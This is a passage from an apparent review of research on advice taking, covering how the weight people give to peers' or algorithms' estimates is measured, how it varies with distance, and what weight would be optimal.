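The estimated weight also depends on how the shift is defined. *Is there negative social influence?* (2014) regresses opinion shifts on initial disagreement and finds a slope of 0.34 with a standard error of 0.09, so weights from about 0.16 to 0.52 are plausible. But it measures a shift by how much the gap to the other person shrinks. Someone who starts at 150, sees 163 and overshoots to 170 gets the same score as someone who stops at 156, because both narrow the gap from 13 to 7.

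### Weights that vary by person and question

The mixed-effects model proposed by Rebholz, Biella and Hütter (2024) allows for differences between people. For person i and question j,

x2 = (1 − wᵢⱼ)·x1 + wᵢⱼ·g + e

wᵢⱼ = b0 + aᵢ + cⱼ

Here b0 is the average weight, aᵢ is how far person i's weight tends to lie above or below that average, and cⱼ is the corresponding difference for question j. The model assumes that the aᵢ and the cⱼ each follow a normal distribution with mean zero, and it estimates the spread of each distribution.

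Rebholz and colleagues object to the ratio because it can involve dividing by small numbers and because it mixes the outcome (the second estimate) with the inputs (the first estimate and the advice). Their regression equation keeps the outcome on one side and the inputs on the other, so researchers can add or remove inputs without inventing a new index.

The model also treats unreliable participants sensibly. It estimates a person's weight as a compromise between that person's own slope and the average, and the person's own slope gets a share of roughly

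τ² / (τ² + σ²/Σd²)

where τ is the standard deviation of weights across people. With τ at 0.24 and noise of 5 units, the participant in the ten-trial example gets 88% from their own data. If all ten distances had been 2, the share would be 8%, and the model would mostly assume that the person is average.

To test whether something changes the weight, researchers add it to the second equation:

wᵢⱼ = b0 + b1·z + aᵢ + cⱼ

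If z is 1 for advice from an algorithm and 0 for advice from a person, b1 is the extra weight that people give the algorithm. Substituting the equation for the weight into the first equation gives the term b1·z·d, so a predictor of the weight enters the regression multiplied by the distance. Entering z on its own would instead test whether people's second estimates are higher when the advice comes from an algorithm.

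In *Time for an Update*, Schreiner, Quevedo Pütter and Rebholz applied the model to scientific evidence instead of peers' estimates. They asked 297 people how likely 20 psychological hypotheses were to be true. One hypothesis was that hungry people are more cooperative. The participants then saw the results of 4 to 12 made-up studies of each hypothesis and answered again. In the model, the share of studies that supported the hypothesis replaced the group figure.

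The weights varied more across people (standard deviation 0.24) than across hypotheses (0.05). People who claimed the most expertise gave the evidence about 0.31 less weight than people who claimed the least, although the researchers had chosen hypotheses that, as far as they knew, nobody had studied. Increasing the number of studies from 4 to 12 raised the weight by about 0.10.

The noise in these answers had a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. If someone's first answer was 5 points from the evidence, the ordinary weight ratio for that trial would have had a standard deviation of about 3, making it almost useless.

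A paper that reports a "mixed-effects regression" hasn't necessarily used this method. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* fits one to the weights from 5,083 trials and finds that advice from an algorithm gets 0.108 more weight than advice from a crowd. The model accounts for differences between people, but its outcome is the ratio from each trial. Trials where the advice was close to the person's first estimate therefore count as much as the others, even though their ratios are noisier.

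### What the reanalyses found

Rebholz and colleagues used data from one of Logg and colleagues' six experiments to replicate the finding that people give more weight to advice from algorithms than from people. The preference appeared among laypeople but not among experts, who gave less weight to advice from either source.

This seems to conflict with the reanalysis by Himmelstein and Budescu, in which experts also adopted algorithms' numbers outright more often than people's. Both results can be true, because the average weight could stay the same if the experts also ignored the algorithm more often or made smaller compromises with it. Himmelstein's dual hurdle model can show these differences, but a slope, like an average weight, cannot.

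The second reanalysis covered sequential collaboration, in which each person sees the previous person's answer and can correct it. People don't make their own estimate first, so the ratio can't be calculated, but researchers can still regress each answer on the one before. Rebholz and colleagues found no evidence that the weight on the previous answer changed along the chain.

Without a first estimate, a regression slope can overstate influence because it also reflects knowledge that people already share. For example, if two people estimate the populations of 50 cities without any contact, their answers will still correlate strongly, because both know that Tokyo is bigger than Bern.

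### Separate weights for several peers

With three peers, the equation becomes

x2 = x1 + w1·(g1 − x1) + w2·(g2 − x1) + w3·(g3 − x1) + e

and the person's own estimate keeps whatever share is left. Someone who treats all four opinions equally has three weights of 0.25. One trial cannot reveal the three weights, since many combinations lead to the same second estimate, but a regression over many trials can.

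Rebholz and colleagues fitted such a model to an experiment that showed people three estimates at once, and found no evidence of unequal weights. According to Schultze and colleagues, Yaniv and Milyavsky's participants seemed to ignore the most distant opinions.

Whether the two findings conflict depends on how the analyst labels the peers. If "peer 1" means the first number on the screen, each position holds the most distant estimate about equally often. The regression would then give all three positions the same weight even if every participant ignored the most distant peer. To test whether participants do this, the analyst has to number the peers by their distance from the participant's own first estimate. Finding no evidence of a difference is also weaker than finding evidence that the weights are equal, particularly when the peers tend to agree, because their separate weights are then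 hard to estimate.

The same approach works when advice arrives piece by piece. Rebholz's dissertation, *Advanced Statistical Modeling of Ecological Constraints in Information Sampling and Utilization* (2023), estimates a weight for each piece without asking people for a new estimate after each one. These weights correlated moderately to strongly with the ones that Bayesian updating would prescribe. A strong correlation doesn't mean that people gave the advice enough weight, because the correlation would be perfect even if they gave every piece half the prescribed weight.

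The additional input can be an instrument instead of a peer. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026), 600 people in groups of four estimated a room's temperature over 25 rounds while seeing a thermometer and the other members' previous estimates. The regression includes the distances to the thermometer and to the peers.

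Leaving out the thermometer could be badly misleading. Suppose a person first estimates 130, the peers say 140 and the thermometer reads 150. If the person ignores the peers and moves halfway to the thermometer, their revised estimate is 140, and the ordinary weight is 1.

Salahshour and colleagues also distorted the peers' estimates by up to 5 units. In some groups they distorted each estimate differently for each member who saw it. In others they distorted it before posting, so several members could see the same wrong number. These groups spent more rounds clustered around a wrong value even though they gave their peers no more weight, so the weight alone cannot predict how well a group will do.

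### When a few distant trials decide the result

Regression solves the problem of close trials by counting distant ones more, but this lets a single very distant trial dominate the slope. Suppose eight trials have a distance of 20 and a weight of 0.3 each, and a ninth has a distance of 400 and the person kept their own answer. Adding the ninth trial lowers the average weight to 0.27, while the slope falls to 0.006. If the ninth distance came from a typing error, that one error has hidden nearly all the influence in the data.

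When estimates are skewed, a few extreme ones are likely to dominate the regression. Mavrodiev and colleagues found a few large outliers on every question and report that these heavily influenced the intercept. They consider the slopes reliable, but they fitted them in raw units, so the people with the most extreme estimates probably had the most influence on the slopes too.

Taking logarithms helps, but not always enough. In their 2017 model, Jayles and colleagues draw the logarithms of people's first estimates from a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. They cut it off at seven orders of magnitude from the centre, but even within those limits a few trials can dominate Σ d².

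A better remedy is to drop the assumption that the real weight is the same every time. If it varies from trial to trial with standard deviation v, the computed weight has variance v² + σ²/d², and the most precise average counts each trial in proportion to

1 / (v² + σ²/d²)

This is roughly proportional to d² at short distances but levels off at long ones, because even a perfectly measured trial shows only how the person responded that one time. With v at 0.2 and noise of 5 units, the trial at a distance of 400 counts about 2.5 times as much as one at 20, instead of 400 times as much. The average for the nine trials is then 0.23.

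Variation of this kind also makes the errors around the line grow with distance. Mavrodiev and colleagues found that the spread of the errors depended on distance for four of their six questions, and they used standard errors that allow for this. This correction makes the margin of error more accurate but does not change which trials determine the slope.

### When the weight depends on the distance

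If people respond differently to near and distant advice, a single slope mostly describes their response to distant advice. Jayles and colleagues modelled the average weight in their 2020 experiment as 0.34 + 0.09·|d|, where |d| is the distance in orders of magnitude. Under this model, a study with an average distance of half an order of magnitude has an average weight of about 0.39, however the distances are spread.

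The slope depends on how the distances are spread. It is 0.41 if all distances between zero and one order of magnitude are equally common, and 0.48 if the distances follow an exponential curve with the same average, so that most are short and a few are long. Two studies of people who behave identically could therefore report different slopes, and neither would match the average weight.

Researchers can let the weight vary with distance in the regression, but they have to choose the right shape for that relationship. Schreiner and colleagues first allowed only a straight-line effect of distance and found no significant effect. When they added a logarithmic term, both terms became significant. With both terms included, the estimated weight rises by about 0.12 as the distance grows to 47 percentage points, then falls back almost to where it started. They added the logarithmic term after seeing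 the first results, so this pattern needs confirming in new data.

### When judge and peer know the same things

Some researchers let the weights on the two estimates vary freely instead of forcing them to add up to 1. Rosbach and colleagues did this with their pathologists and got weights of 0.55 for the pathologist's own first estimate and 0.44 for the AI program's. The total of 0.99 is close to 1, which supports the idea that second estimates were a mix of the two.

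Rosbach and colleagues also fitted the model separately with and without time pressure, and the program's weight was 0.48 with it and 0.41 without. Separate regressions don't provide a margin of error for that difference of 0.07. A single model that let the weight depend on time pressure would have provided one. They tested the difference with their bounded score instead, although that score behaves oddly when people overshoot the advice or move away from it.

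They warn that regression weights become hard to interpret when judge and advisor have the same information, for example when both look at the same tissue. If their estimates correlate at 0.9, the standard error of each weight is about 2.3 times what it would be if the estimates were unrelated. Forcing the weights to add up to 1 doesn't solve this, because people who know the same things rarely disagree by much. At that correlation, the typical distance between their estimates is about a third of what it would be for unrelated estimates with the same spread. Researchers can avoid the problem by making up advice at fixed distances from the judge's first estimate.

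### Influence that leaves the best guess unchanged

All these methods treat a trial with no disagreement as uninformative, which is right for measuring how far people move. But a peer who agrees can still increase someone's confidence. Suppose someone estimates 100 and is 95% sure that the answer lies between 80 and 120. If an equally well-informed peer with separate evidence also says 100, the best guess should stay at 100, but the 95% range should narrow to about 86–114.

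In *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, Soll, Palley and Rader (2022) asked people for probabilities across all the possible answers, before and after advice. Their measure, the "influence of advice", reflects changes in confidence as well as in the best guess. When a good advisor largely agreed with people, their best guesses and accuracy barely changed, but their confidence rose significantly. The usual weights therefore understate how much people use advice.

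This may not be good for them, because most people are already too confident and agreement can make that worse. The narrower range in the example is justified only because the peer had separate evidence. If both people had read the same newspaper article, the range should hardly narrow.

Greater accuracy can also come with lower confidence. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel found that people who saw their peers' estimates before forming their own opinion weighted those estimates without bias. They gave more accurate answers than people who already had an opinion, but they were less confident.

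Measuring whole distributions takes more of participants' time, and many people find probabilities hard to state. A simpler option is to ask for a low and a high estimate, as Yaniv did in 2004, before and after the advice. This shows whether the range narrowed, but not how the probabilities changed within it.

### Which method for which question

| Question | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| How far did this person move on this trial? | The ordinary weight, if the distance is large compared with the noise |
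| How strongly does the group figure pull estimates overall? | The regression slope, with a check on the most distant trials |
| Do people, questions or sources of advice differ? | A mixed-effects regression with predictors of the weight |
| Which of several peers did people follow? | A separate weight for each peer, over many trials |
| How often do people keep, compromise or adopt? | A histogram or the dual hurdle model |
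| Does agreement make people more confident? | Ranges or whole distributions, before and after the advice |

Researchers should also plot x2 − x1 against d for any of the questions about movement. People who kept their answer lie on the horizontal axis, and people who adopted the group figure lie on a diagonal with a slope of 1. A single wild guess that determines the slope is visible far out at the edge of the plot.

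## How the weight changes with distance

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people give more or less weight to a group figure that is far from their own estimate. In some the weight falls with distance, in some it rises and then slowly falls, and in some it keeps rising until the group figure is hundreds of times larger or smaller than the person's own. This matters for a panel of forecasters because, if people discount distant opinions, the member whose forecast is furthest from the others moves the smallest share of the way towards them.

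### Historical dates

Yaniv expected the weight to fall with distance because research on attitudes suggested that it would. In an older experiment by Bochner and Insko, people each read a message recommending between 0 and 8 hours of sleep. Most of them thought that seven or eight hours was right. The lower the recommended number, the smaller the share of the distance they moved towards it.

In his second and third studies, Yaniv tested whether the same is true of estimates, using near, intermediate and far dates. 48 students saw real answers in the second study, and 76 saw made-up ones in the third. The table splits each sample in half by the accuracy of the students' first estimates.

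| Students and advice | Near | Intermediate | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better informed, real advice | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Less well informed, real advice | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Better informed, made-up advice | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Less well informed, made-up advice | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The better-informed students gave distant advice less weight in both studies. The other students showed no clear pattern with real advice. With made-up advice, their weights fell with distance from 0.42 to 0.29 when the advice pointed towards the true date, but did not fall steadily when it pointed away (0.34, 0.28 and 0.34). So the evidence that weight falls with distance is good for people who know something about the question, but weak for others.

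Yaniv suggests that people whose guesses are usually close to the truth take a large disagreement to mean that the advisor is wrong, while people whose guesses are usually poor suspect that they are wrong themselves. That would be a sensible way to use distance, since an advisor who gives a good estimator a very different date is probably a bad one.

### City distances and calories

Schultze and colleagues objected that three broad categories of distance cannot show how the weight changes within the nearest one. In their first experiment, 27 students estimated the distances between 60 pairs of European capitals. The advice was 5% to 75% above or below the student's own estimate, in steps of 5%. The students believed it came from someone who ranked 7th out of 100 for accuracy. Earlier studies suggested that people give such an advisor a weight of about 0.5, which left room for the weight to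 rise or fall.

The weight rose steeply at short distances and then declined slowly. When the advice was 5% away, students kept their own answer about 80% of the time. This share dropped quickly as the distance grew and was roughly stable from 20% onwards.

Five more experiments tested whether the result depended on the task, the advisor or the range of distances.

| Experiment | Students | Quantity | Furthest advice | What it tested |
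|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | City distances | 75% | The shape of the curve |
| 2 | 31 | Calories | 75% | A different task |
| 3 | 39 | City distances | 150% | Good and poor advisors |
| 4 | 104 | City distances | 140% | Many distances or only four |
| 5 | 45 | Historical dates | 1.5 times the typical deviation in a pretest | A task like Yaniv's |
| 6 | 98 | Calories | 150% | A larger sample |

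The steep rise appeared every time. In the third experiment, students ignored the good advisor on about 20% of trials once the advice was moderately far away, and ignored an advisor ranked 78th almost twice as often. In the fourth, half the students saw advice at only four distances (20%, 55%, 90% and 125%) and responded like the others. This makes it unlikely that Yaniv's categories changed how people behaved, though they could have hidden part of the curve.

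Across all six experiments, with more than 19,000 trials, the average weight roughly followed

w = 0.101·ln(d) − 0.0016·d

where d is the size of the distance in per cent. This gives a weight of about 0.15 at 5%, 0.27 at 20%, 0.32 at the peak near 64%, and 0.27 at 150%.

The fall after the peak is much less certain than the rise before it. A formula with a positive logarithmic term and a negative linear term must eventually turn down, even if the weight people give to advice does not. Schultze and colleagues therefore split the data at the peak and fitted a straight line to each side. The rise was significant in all six experiments, but the fall was significant in only three and not in the combined data.

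Some of the fall could also come from measuring the weight on the plain scale. In the experiments on cities and calories, advice more than about 75% away from the student's estimate was always above it, because advice that far below would have looked absurd or been negative. Suppose someone always moves 35% of the way towards the advice on the log scale. Their plain weight is 0.30 when the advice is 64% above their estimate and 0.25 when it is 150% above, a drop about as large as the one in the fitted curve. This cannot explain the declines in the first two experiments, where the advice was above and below the students' estimates equally often.

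### Very hard questions

In the 2017 French experiment, Jayles and colleagues found that the average log weight rose linearly until the group figure was about 2.5 orders of magnitude from the person's own estimate, or roughly 300 times larger or smaller. It then levelled off, although only about 14% of the data lay beyond three orders of magnitude. As the distance grew, people kept their own answer less often and compromised more often, while the share who adopted the group figure did not change. The Japanese experiment showed the same pattern.

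The same researchers found the rise again in later work. In 2020, Jayles and colleagues found it with questions that ranged from counting objects in a picture to estimating astronomical quantities, after excluding log weights above 100 or below −100, which made up less than 1% of the data. In one of the 2021 experiments, they found it whether people saw a list of estimates or an average. When the list was in ascending order, though, people followed their peers least if the average was slightly below their own estimate rather than equal to it.

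So the pattern is reliable, but distance may not cause it. Unlike Schultze and colleagues, these researchers did not set how far the advice was from each person's estimate. The people furthest from the group therefore probably knew least and had the most reason to listen, and some of their wild guesses may have moved closer to the group's estimates just because they reconsidered them.

Combining questions can also make the weight appear to rise with distance, even if it is constant within every question. Answers to the hardest questions are the most spread out, so most of the long distances come from those questions, and people may follow their peers more on them. The constant share of adoptions is some evidence against all this, because people who know nothing about a question should be more willing to copy the group figure outright.

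### Why the weight might rise or fall

Yaniv's prediction came from social judgment theory, which Sherif and Hovland set out in 1961. It holds that people have a "latitude of acceptance", a range of opinions they are willing to consider. They move towards a message inside that range and reject one far outside it. They should therefore move most when the message is a moderate distance from their own opinion, and less when it is a long way off.

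Schultze and colleagues give a simple version. If distances are scaled so that movement stops at d = 1, then

movement = d − d²

and dividing by d gives a weight of 1 − d. The movement rises and falls, while the weight only falls.

They prefer what they call a stimulus-response model, in which people move further when the advice is further away, but each extra unit of distance adds less movement than the one before. For example, movement might be proportional to d^0.8, where d is the distance to the advice. People would then move 6.3 times as far towards advice ten times as far away, and the weight would be 37% lower. Because the weight falls in this model too, we can't use a falling weight to tell which theory is right. The difference is that under the stimulus-response model, people never move less because the advice is further away.

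Neither theory explains the low weights at short distances without an extra assumption. Schultze and colleagues propose a "region of practical equivalence", a range of numbers that a person treats as the same as their own estimate. For example, someone who estimates 1,000 km and hears 1,050 km may see no disagreement to resolve.

Each person's zone has a sharp edge, but the average weight can still rise smoothly with distance if the zones differ in width. Suppose everyone moves 40% of the way to advice outside their zone and ignores advice inside it, and the edges of the zones are spread evenly between 1% and 20% from people's estimates. Advice 5% away falls inside the zone for 79% of people, so the average weight is 0.08. The average rises to 0.19 for advice 10% away and 0.40 for advice 20% away.

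The evidence on movement favours the stimulus-response model. In all six experiments, students moved further when the advice was further away, and only the sixth, with its larger sample, showed clear signs that the increase was slowing. Even Yaniv's results fit, since multiplying the better-informed students' weights by the made-up distances gives movements of about 5, 12 and 17 years.

A study of doctors found a similar result with real advice. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, asked 157 British general practitioners to estimate the risk of bowel cancer for 20 fictional patients, then showed them the estimate from an established risk calculator. The doctors' movement followed a curve with the terms 0.78·d − 0.002·d², where d is the distance in percentage points. The curve rises until about 195 points, so it does not turn down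 anywhere on the 100-point scale. These doctors did not ignore the calculator when it conflicted with their own judgment, as experienced doctors had claimed to do in earlier interviews.

Some advice may still be too extreme for people to consider. They would probably give no weight to a stranger who said Paris is 40,000 km from Berlin. But advice 150% above someone's estimate is often believable, and a doctor has good reason to take a validated calculator seriously even when it disagrees with their own estimate.

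### How far the findings fit together

Yaniv's results conflict with those of Schultze and colleagues mostly at short distances, which Yaniv hardly tested. Yaniv's nearest made-up dates were 15 years from the student's own, while Schultze and colleagues went down to 2 years. A study that begins where the steep rise is ending will find only a flat stretch or a decline. The remaining difference is that Yaniv's better-informed students discounted distant dates more clearly than the students in Schultze and colleagues' fifth experiment. Schultze and colleagues did not split those results by knowledge, and if less well-informed students hardly respond to distance, including them would flatten the curve.

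The French results are harder to reconcile with the others. Advice 150% above an estimate is 2.5 times as large, or 0.4 orders of magnitude away. The whole curve from the city and calorie experiments therefore covers less than a sixth of the upward range over which the French weights were still rising. Students began to discount advice when it was twice their own estimate, whereas the weight French participants gave to advice was still rising at a hundred times theirs.

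The log scale can explain only part of this rise. Someone who always moves 30% of the way on the plain scale has a log weight of 0.38 when the group figure is twice their estimate and 0.57 when it is ten times their estimate. But when the group figure is below their estimate, the same rule makes the log weight fall with distance, whereas the French weights rose with distance in both directions.

The difficulty of the questions is a better explanation, and it is the one Jayles and colleagues give for their disagreement with Yaniv. Someone who guesses 1,000 km between two European capitals and hears 10,000 knows that Europe is not that big. But on a question like the number of stars in the Milky Way, a person who guesses a billion and hears a hundred billion may have no reason to think the second number less likely than the first. In their 2020 paper, Jayles and colleagues argue that estimates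 should be scaled by how widely people's answers to the question vary, so that the same distance counts for less when answers vary more. Their graph of weight against distance still uses plain orders of magnitude, so it does not show whether this scaling would reconcile their results with Yaniv's.

Other studies are just as divided. Love and colleagues cite one experiment by Mesbah and colleagues in which distant advice got more weight and one by Logg and colleagues in which distance made no difference. *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers* (2021) reports that weight fell slightly with distance in at least one of its groups, but the effect was barely significant. I think how much people know about the question probably explains much of the disagreement, but nobody seems to have tested this properly. A proper test would assign the distance at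 random, scale it by the spread of answers, and use both easy and hard questions.

### Rounding and clipping at short distances

The low weights for near advice come from exactly the trials where the weight is least reliable, so they could be an artefact.

Clipping is unlikely to have produced these results. Schultze and colleagues clipped weights to between 0 and 1, which pulls noisy averages towards 0.5. This would have raised the weights for near advice, but they were still the lowest, so the real rise with distance is, if anything, steeper than the published one. Clipping or exclusion could exaggerate a fall like Yaniv's between near and intermediate advice, but it should have little effect between intermediate and far advice, where the distances are long.

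Rounding is a more serious worry. It could explain many of the kept answers at the shortest distances in the calorie experiments, because people who answer in multiples of ten cannot make a very small move.

Rounding probably does not account for all of the kept answers. In the first calorie experiment, the share of kept answers continued to fall until the advice was 35–40% away. At that distance, someone who puts a food at 200 calories and wants to move 30% of the way would change their answer by more than 20, which rounding to tens would not hide. People are less likely to round years, and students estimating historical dates still kept their answer about 80% of the time when the advice was closest. But whole years are also a form of rounding, so when the advice is 2 years away, anyone who wants to move less than a quarter of the distance will type the same year.

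The share of people who keep their answer is still safer evidence here than the average weight, because calculating it doesn't require dividing by the distance. Suppose ten people see very close advice. Eight keep their answers, one moves halfway, and one makes a small slip that produces a weight of 6. The average weight is 0.65, which makes it look as if the group relied heavily on the advice, even though 80% kept their answers. Clipping doesn't affect this share either, as long as researchers count unchanged answers rather than clipped weights of 0. Researchers should also report how people rounded, since rounding is the main thing that can still inflate the share.

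### Agreement raises confidence

People who keep their answer after seeing advice close to it may still become more confident in it. Schultze and colleagues asked students to rate their confidence from 1 to 7 before and after the advice. In the first experiment, the fitted model implies that confidence rose by about 0.9 points when the advice was 5% away. The gain shrank with distance and was indistinguishable from zero once the advice was 35–40% away.

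Confidence followed a similar pattern in the other experiments, except that in the fourth a poor advisor's agreement made little difference. Pálfi and colleagues measured the doctors' confidence by asking for a range around each estimate. The average width of the range shrank from 18.5 to 16.0 percentage points after the calculator's advice, and ranges narrowed more when the calculator's estimate was closer to the doctor's.

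The students' extra confidence was misplaced, because the computer had produced the "advice" from their own answers, but they had no way of knowing this.

### Distant opinions in a list

When people see several opinions at once, they can discount the distant ones and still follow the rest. Yaniv and Milyavsky call this egocentric trimming. They showed 170 students two, four or eight real answers to questions about dates, then compared the students' second estimates with the predictions of several simple rules.

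When students saw four or eight opinions, the rule that best predicted their second estimates was to drop the two opinions furthest from the student's own and average the rest with it. With eight opinions, this rule's predictions were off by 29.0 years on average, compared with 33.0 for the median of all nine opinions, including the student's own, and 35.5 for the mean. With two opinions, the median predicted best.

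This is weaker evidence for trimming than it looks. The students kept their first estimate in about 39% of cases, and dropping the most distant opinions moves a rule's prediction closer to that estimate. The rule could therefore predict better than the others even if nobody singled out distant opinions. Yaniv and Milyavsky did not include a rule that averages all the opinions but gives extra weight to the student's own, which would have been a fairer comparison.

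Their second experiment is more convincing. Each of 75 students saw a near and a far opinion together, the far one three times as distant from the student's own estimate. In a regression, the students' own estimates got an average weight of 0.49, the near opinion 0.37 and the far one 0.16. The far opinion's weight was only 0.10 among better-informed students and 0.23 among the others, which again suggests that people discount distant advice more when they know the subject. Despite its lower weight, the far opinion moved the average student slightly more than the near one, because 0.16 of three units is 0.48, compared with 0.37 of one unit.

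Ignoring outliers can be a good idea, but distance from one's own estimate is a poor way to find them. Yaniv and Milyavsky found that, for students who had seen four opinions, dropping the two furthest from the student's own estimate left an average error of 50.0 years. Dropping the highest and lowest of all five estimates, even if one was the student's own, left an average error of 40.4 years.

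## How much weight people give their peers, and how much would serve them

People usually give a peer's opinion less weight than their own, whether or not the two are far apart. Bailey and colleagues pooled 346 average weights from 129 data sets with a total of 17,296 participants. The overall average was 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42).

People differ more than that narrow interval suggests. Sampling error explained less than 1% of the variation among the averages. About 57% came from differences between conditions within a study, and 43% from differences between studies. If the underlying averages follow a roughly normal curve, 95% of them lie between about 0.07 and 0.71, so the overall figure is a poor guide to the result of the next experiment.

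The description of the advisor made the most difference. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. When the description was neutral, they moved further on subjective or uncertain questions than on objective ones.

Bailey and colleagues say that only the perceived quality of advice, not its actual accuracy, uniquely predicted its weight. But they could code accuracy for only 35% of the averages, so they left it out of the model that compared the predictors. They also report that people treat a poor advisor differently from an unknown one (p = 0.037), but they say in their discussion that there is no difference and explain why.

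The true average may be lower than 0.39. Small studies reported higher weights than large ones, which can happen when studies with low weights go unpublished. A standard correction for this added eight hypothetical missing studies, all with below-average weights. Separate corrections for the three kinds of advisor lowered the averages to 0.29, 0.36 and 0.41, though a formal test found no significant bias for any of the three kinds. Small studies may also have reported higher weights because their tasks or advisors differed from those in large studies. Clipping negative weights to zero will also have raised some of the averages.

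### Age, gender and country

Bailey and colleagues found no effect of age, gender or individualism (how far a country's culture puts the individual before the group). The age result mostly applies to adults under 65, since only two studies included children or teenagers and only one included older adults.

Schultze and Chen give good reasons not to conclude much from the result for individualism. The pooled studies used different tasks and incentives, which adds noise that could hide a cultural difference. The gap between their own Chinese and German students, for instance, was 0.07, while the standard deviation between studies in the meta-analysis was about 0.12.

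One comparison of students can't establish a difference between two cultures, though. The German students were also five years older on average, which may have affected how they used the advice.

### When the source is a group

Fewer than 6% of the studies in the meta-analysis examined the effect of getting several pieces of advice. The more specialised experiments suggest that people care more about whether their peers agree than about how many peers there are.

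*Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds?* (Mannes, 2009) reports four studies of how people use group judgments. Participants rated larger groups as more accurate than smaller ones and relied more on groups than on individuals, but group size made only a modest difference to how far they moved. Similarly, when 172 people estimated ages from photographs in *Lay statistics and advice taking* (Fernandez Duque, 2019), it made only a small difference whether the advice came from one person or was the average of three.

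In *Crowd control*, Jayles and colleagues varied how many estimates people saw and how similar those estimates were. They asked 216 students 36 questions and showed each student between 1 and 11 estimates from a group of twelve. The computer chose estimates at random, those closest to the group's median, or those closest to a value somewhat above it.

With random estimates, the average weight hardly changed as the number of estimates grew. With estimates near the median, it rose sharply between one estimate and three, then fell. This makes sense if people respond to agreement, because the three estimates nearest the median are usually very similar and each further one is less so. Across the conditions with more than one estimate, students gave the average estimate less weight the more the estimates differed. Part of this effect could come from using one weight for a whole list, which can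 hide how people treat outliers.

Agreement among peers can be a good reason to give their answers more weight. Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier show in *How wise is the crowd* that when people answer independently and without bias, those who agree tend to be more accurate, because large errors would usually put their answers far apart. But three colleagues who all read the same report may agree closely and still be wrong, because their answers aren't independent. In six experiments with 1,197 British participants, people inferred accuracy from agreement, but less strongly when the informants were systematically biased.

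As in the comparison of lists with averages, the students in *Crowd control* gave the group figure more weight when it was above their own estimate than when it was below. This helped them, because people tend to underestimate large quantities. The logarithm of the median answer was about 0.9 times the logarithm of the true value, so if the true value were a million, the median answer would be about 250,000.

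Jayles and colleagues suggest that people use their peers' estimates selectively to correct this bias. But students who simply guessed higher the second time would produce the same pattern, because the increase would count as movement towards a higher group figure and away from a lower one. Having some students revise without seeing any estimates would have helped to separate the two explanations.

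### The best weight

To say whether 0.39 is too low, we need to know how accurate the two estimates are. Suppose the personal estimate and the group figure are both unbiased, with independent errors whose variances are σ1² and σg². If a person gives the group figure a weight of w, the variance of the error in the second estimate is

(1 − w)²·σ1² + w²·σg²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

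(1 − w)·σ1² = w·σg²

and so the best weight is

w* = σ1² / (σ1² + σg²)

The best weight to give one peer who is as accurate as the person is 0.5. It is 0.8 if the peer's typical error is half the person's, and 0.2 if it is twice the person's.

Now suppose the group figure is the mean of n equally good peers. Averaging divides the variance by n, so σg² = σ1²/n and

w* = n / (n + 1)

This treats all n + 1 people equally. The table shows what different weights do to someone whose own typical error is 10 units.

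| Group figure | Best weight | Error at a weight of 0.39 | Error at 0.5 | Error at the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One peer | 0.50 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Mean of 3 peers | 0.75 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Mean of 8 peers | 0.89 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| Mean of 11 peers | 0.92 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 2.9 |

Giving a single peer's estimate a weight of 0.39 instead of 0.5 barely increases the error, but giving the mean of eight peers' estimates that same weight makes the error nearly twice as large as it would be at the best weight.

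So 0.5 is the wrong benchmark for a group average. Bailey and colleagues use it for all advice, and take the weight of 0.48 given to high-quality advisors as a sign that people may discount advice less than researchers thought. But they counted averages of several people as high-quality advice, along with advice from experts. The best weight for such sources can be well above 0.5, so people may fall further short of the best weight with these sources, at 0.48, than with an ordinary peer, at 0.37.

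The formula for n peers assumes that their errors are independent. If all the errors, including the person's own, are equally correlated, n/(n + 1) is still the best weight, but using it helps less. If only the peers' errors are correlated with each other, the best weight falls. For eight peers with a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.64, and adding more such peers cannot raise it above 0.67. People who pay little attention to group size therefore make a smaller mistake when the group's members rely on the same sources.

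Schultze and Chen's rainfall task allows a more direct comparison, because the best weight can be calculated from the number of measurements behind each estimate. The best weight on the advisor's estimate was 0.5 when the student and the advisor each had three measurements. It rose to 0.67 if the advisor had six instead, and fell to 0.33 if the student did. Either change should have moved the weight students gave the advice by about 17 percentage points.

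The German students gave the advice about 9 points more weight when the advisor had more measurements, and 4 points less when they had more themselves. The Chinese students gave it 5 points more weight when the advisor had more, but showed no clear change when they had more themselves. The Chinese students' average weight was closer to 0.5, the best weight overall, but they adjusted less to the quality of the information on each question.

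### Most of the gain comes from moving at all

The 30 students in Yaniv's first study gave their advisors an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of them averaged below 0.5. The advisors' estimates were slightly more accurate than the students' first estimates, with an average error of 49.6 years compared with 56.2.

These moves were small, but they reduced the students' average error by about 20%, to 44.8 years. If the students had copied the advisor every time, it would have been about 49.6 years.

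The variance formula explains why a low weight can work so well. The share of the possible reduction in average squared error that someone achieves is

1 − (1 − w/w*)²

A person who moves half as far towards a peer's estimate as they should gets 75% of the benefit, because each further step helps less and makes almost no difference near the best weight.

For each trial, Yaniv worked out the weight that would have brought the student closest to the truth. These weights averaged 0.44, which was 0.17 more than students gave. Adding 0.17 to every weight would have reduced the error of the better-informed half from 38.9 to 37.8 years, and that of the other half from 50.7 to 48.1. This further gain was not statistically significant.

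The 0.44 is a rough figure. The formula gives about 0.56 for the average errors of students and advisors, if those errors were independent and unbiased. Adding 0.17 to the weight on every trial also keeps the students' pattern of responses, so someone who ignored the advice would move only 17% of the way towards it, and someone who adopted it would overshoot. Students who averaged consistently might have gained more.

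Yaniv concludes that considering another opinion matters more than weighting it exactly. This is convincing for one peer but much less so for a group, because someone who gives the mean of eight peers a weight of 0.27 gets only about half of the possible reduction in squared error.

### Why people favour their own estimate

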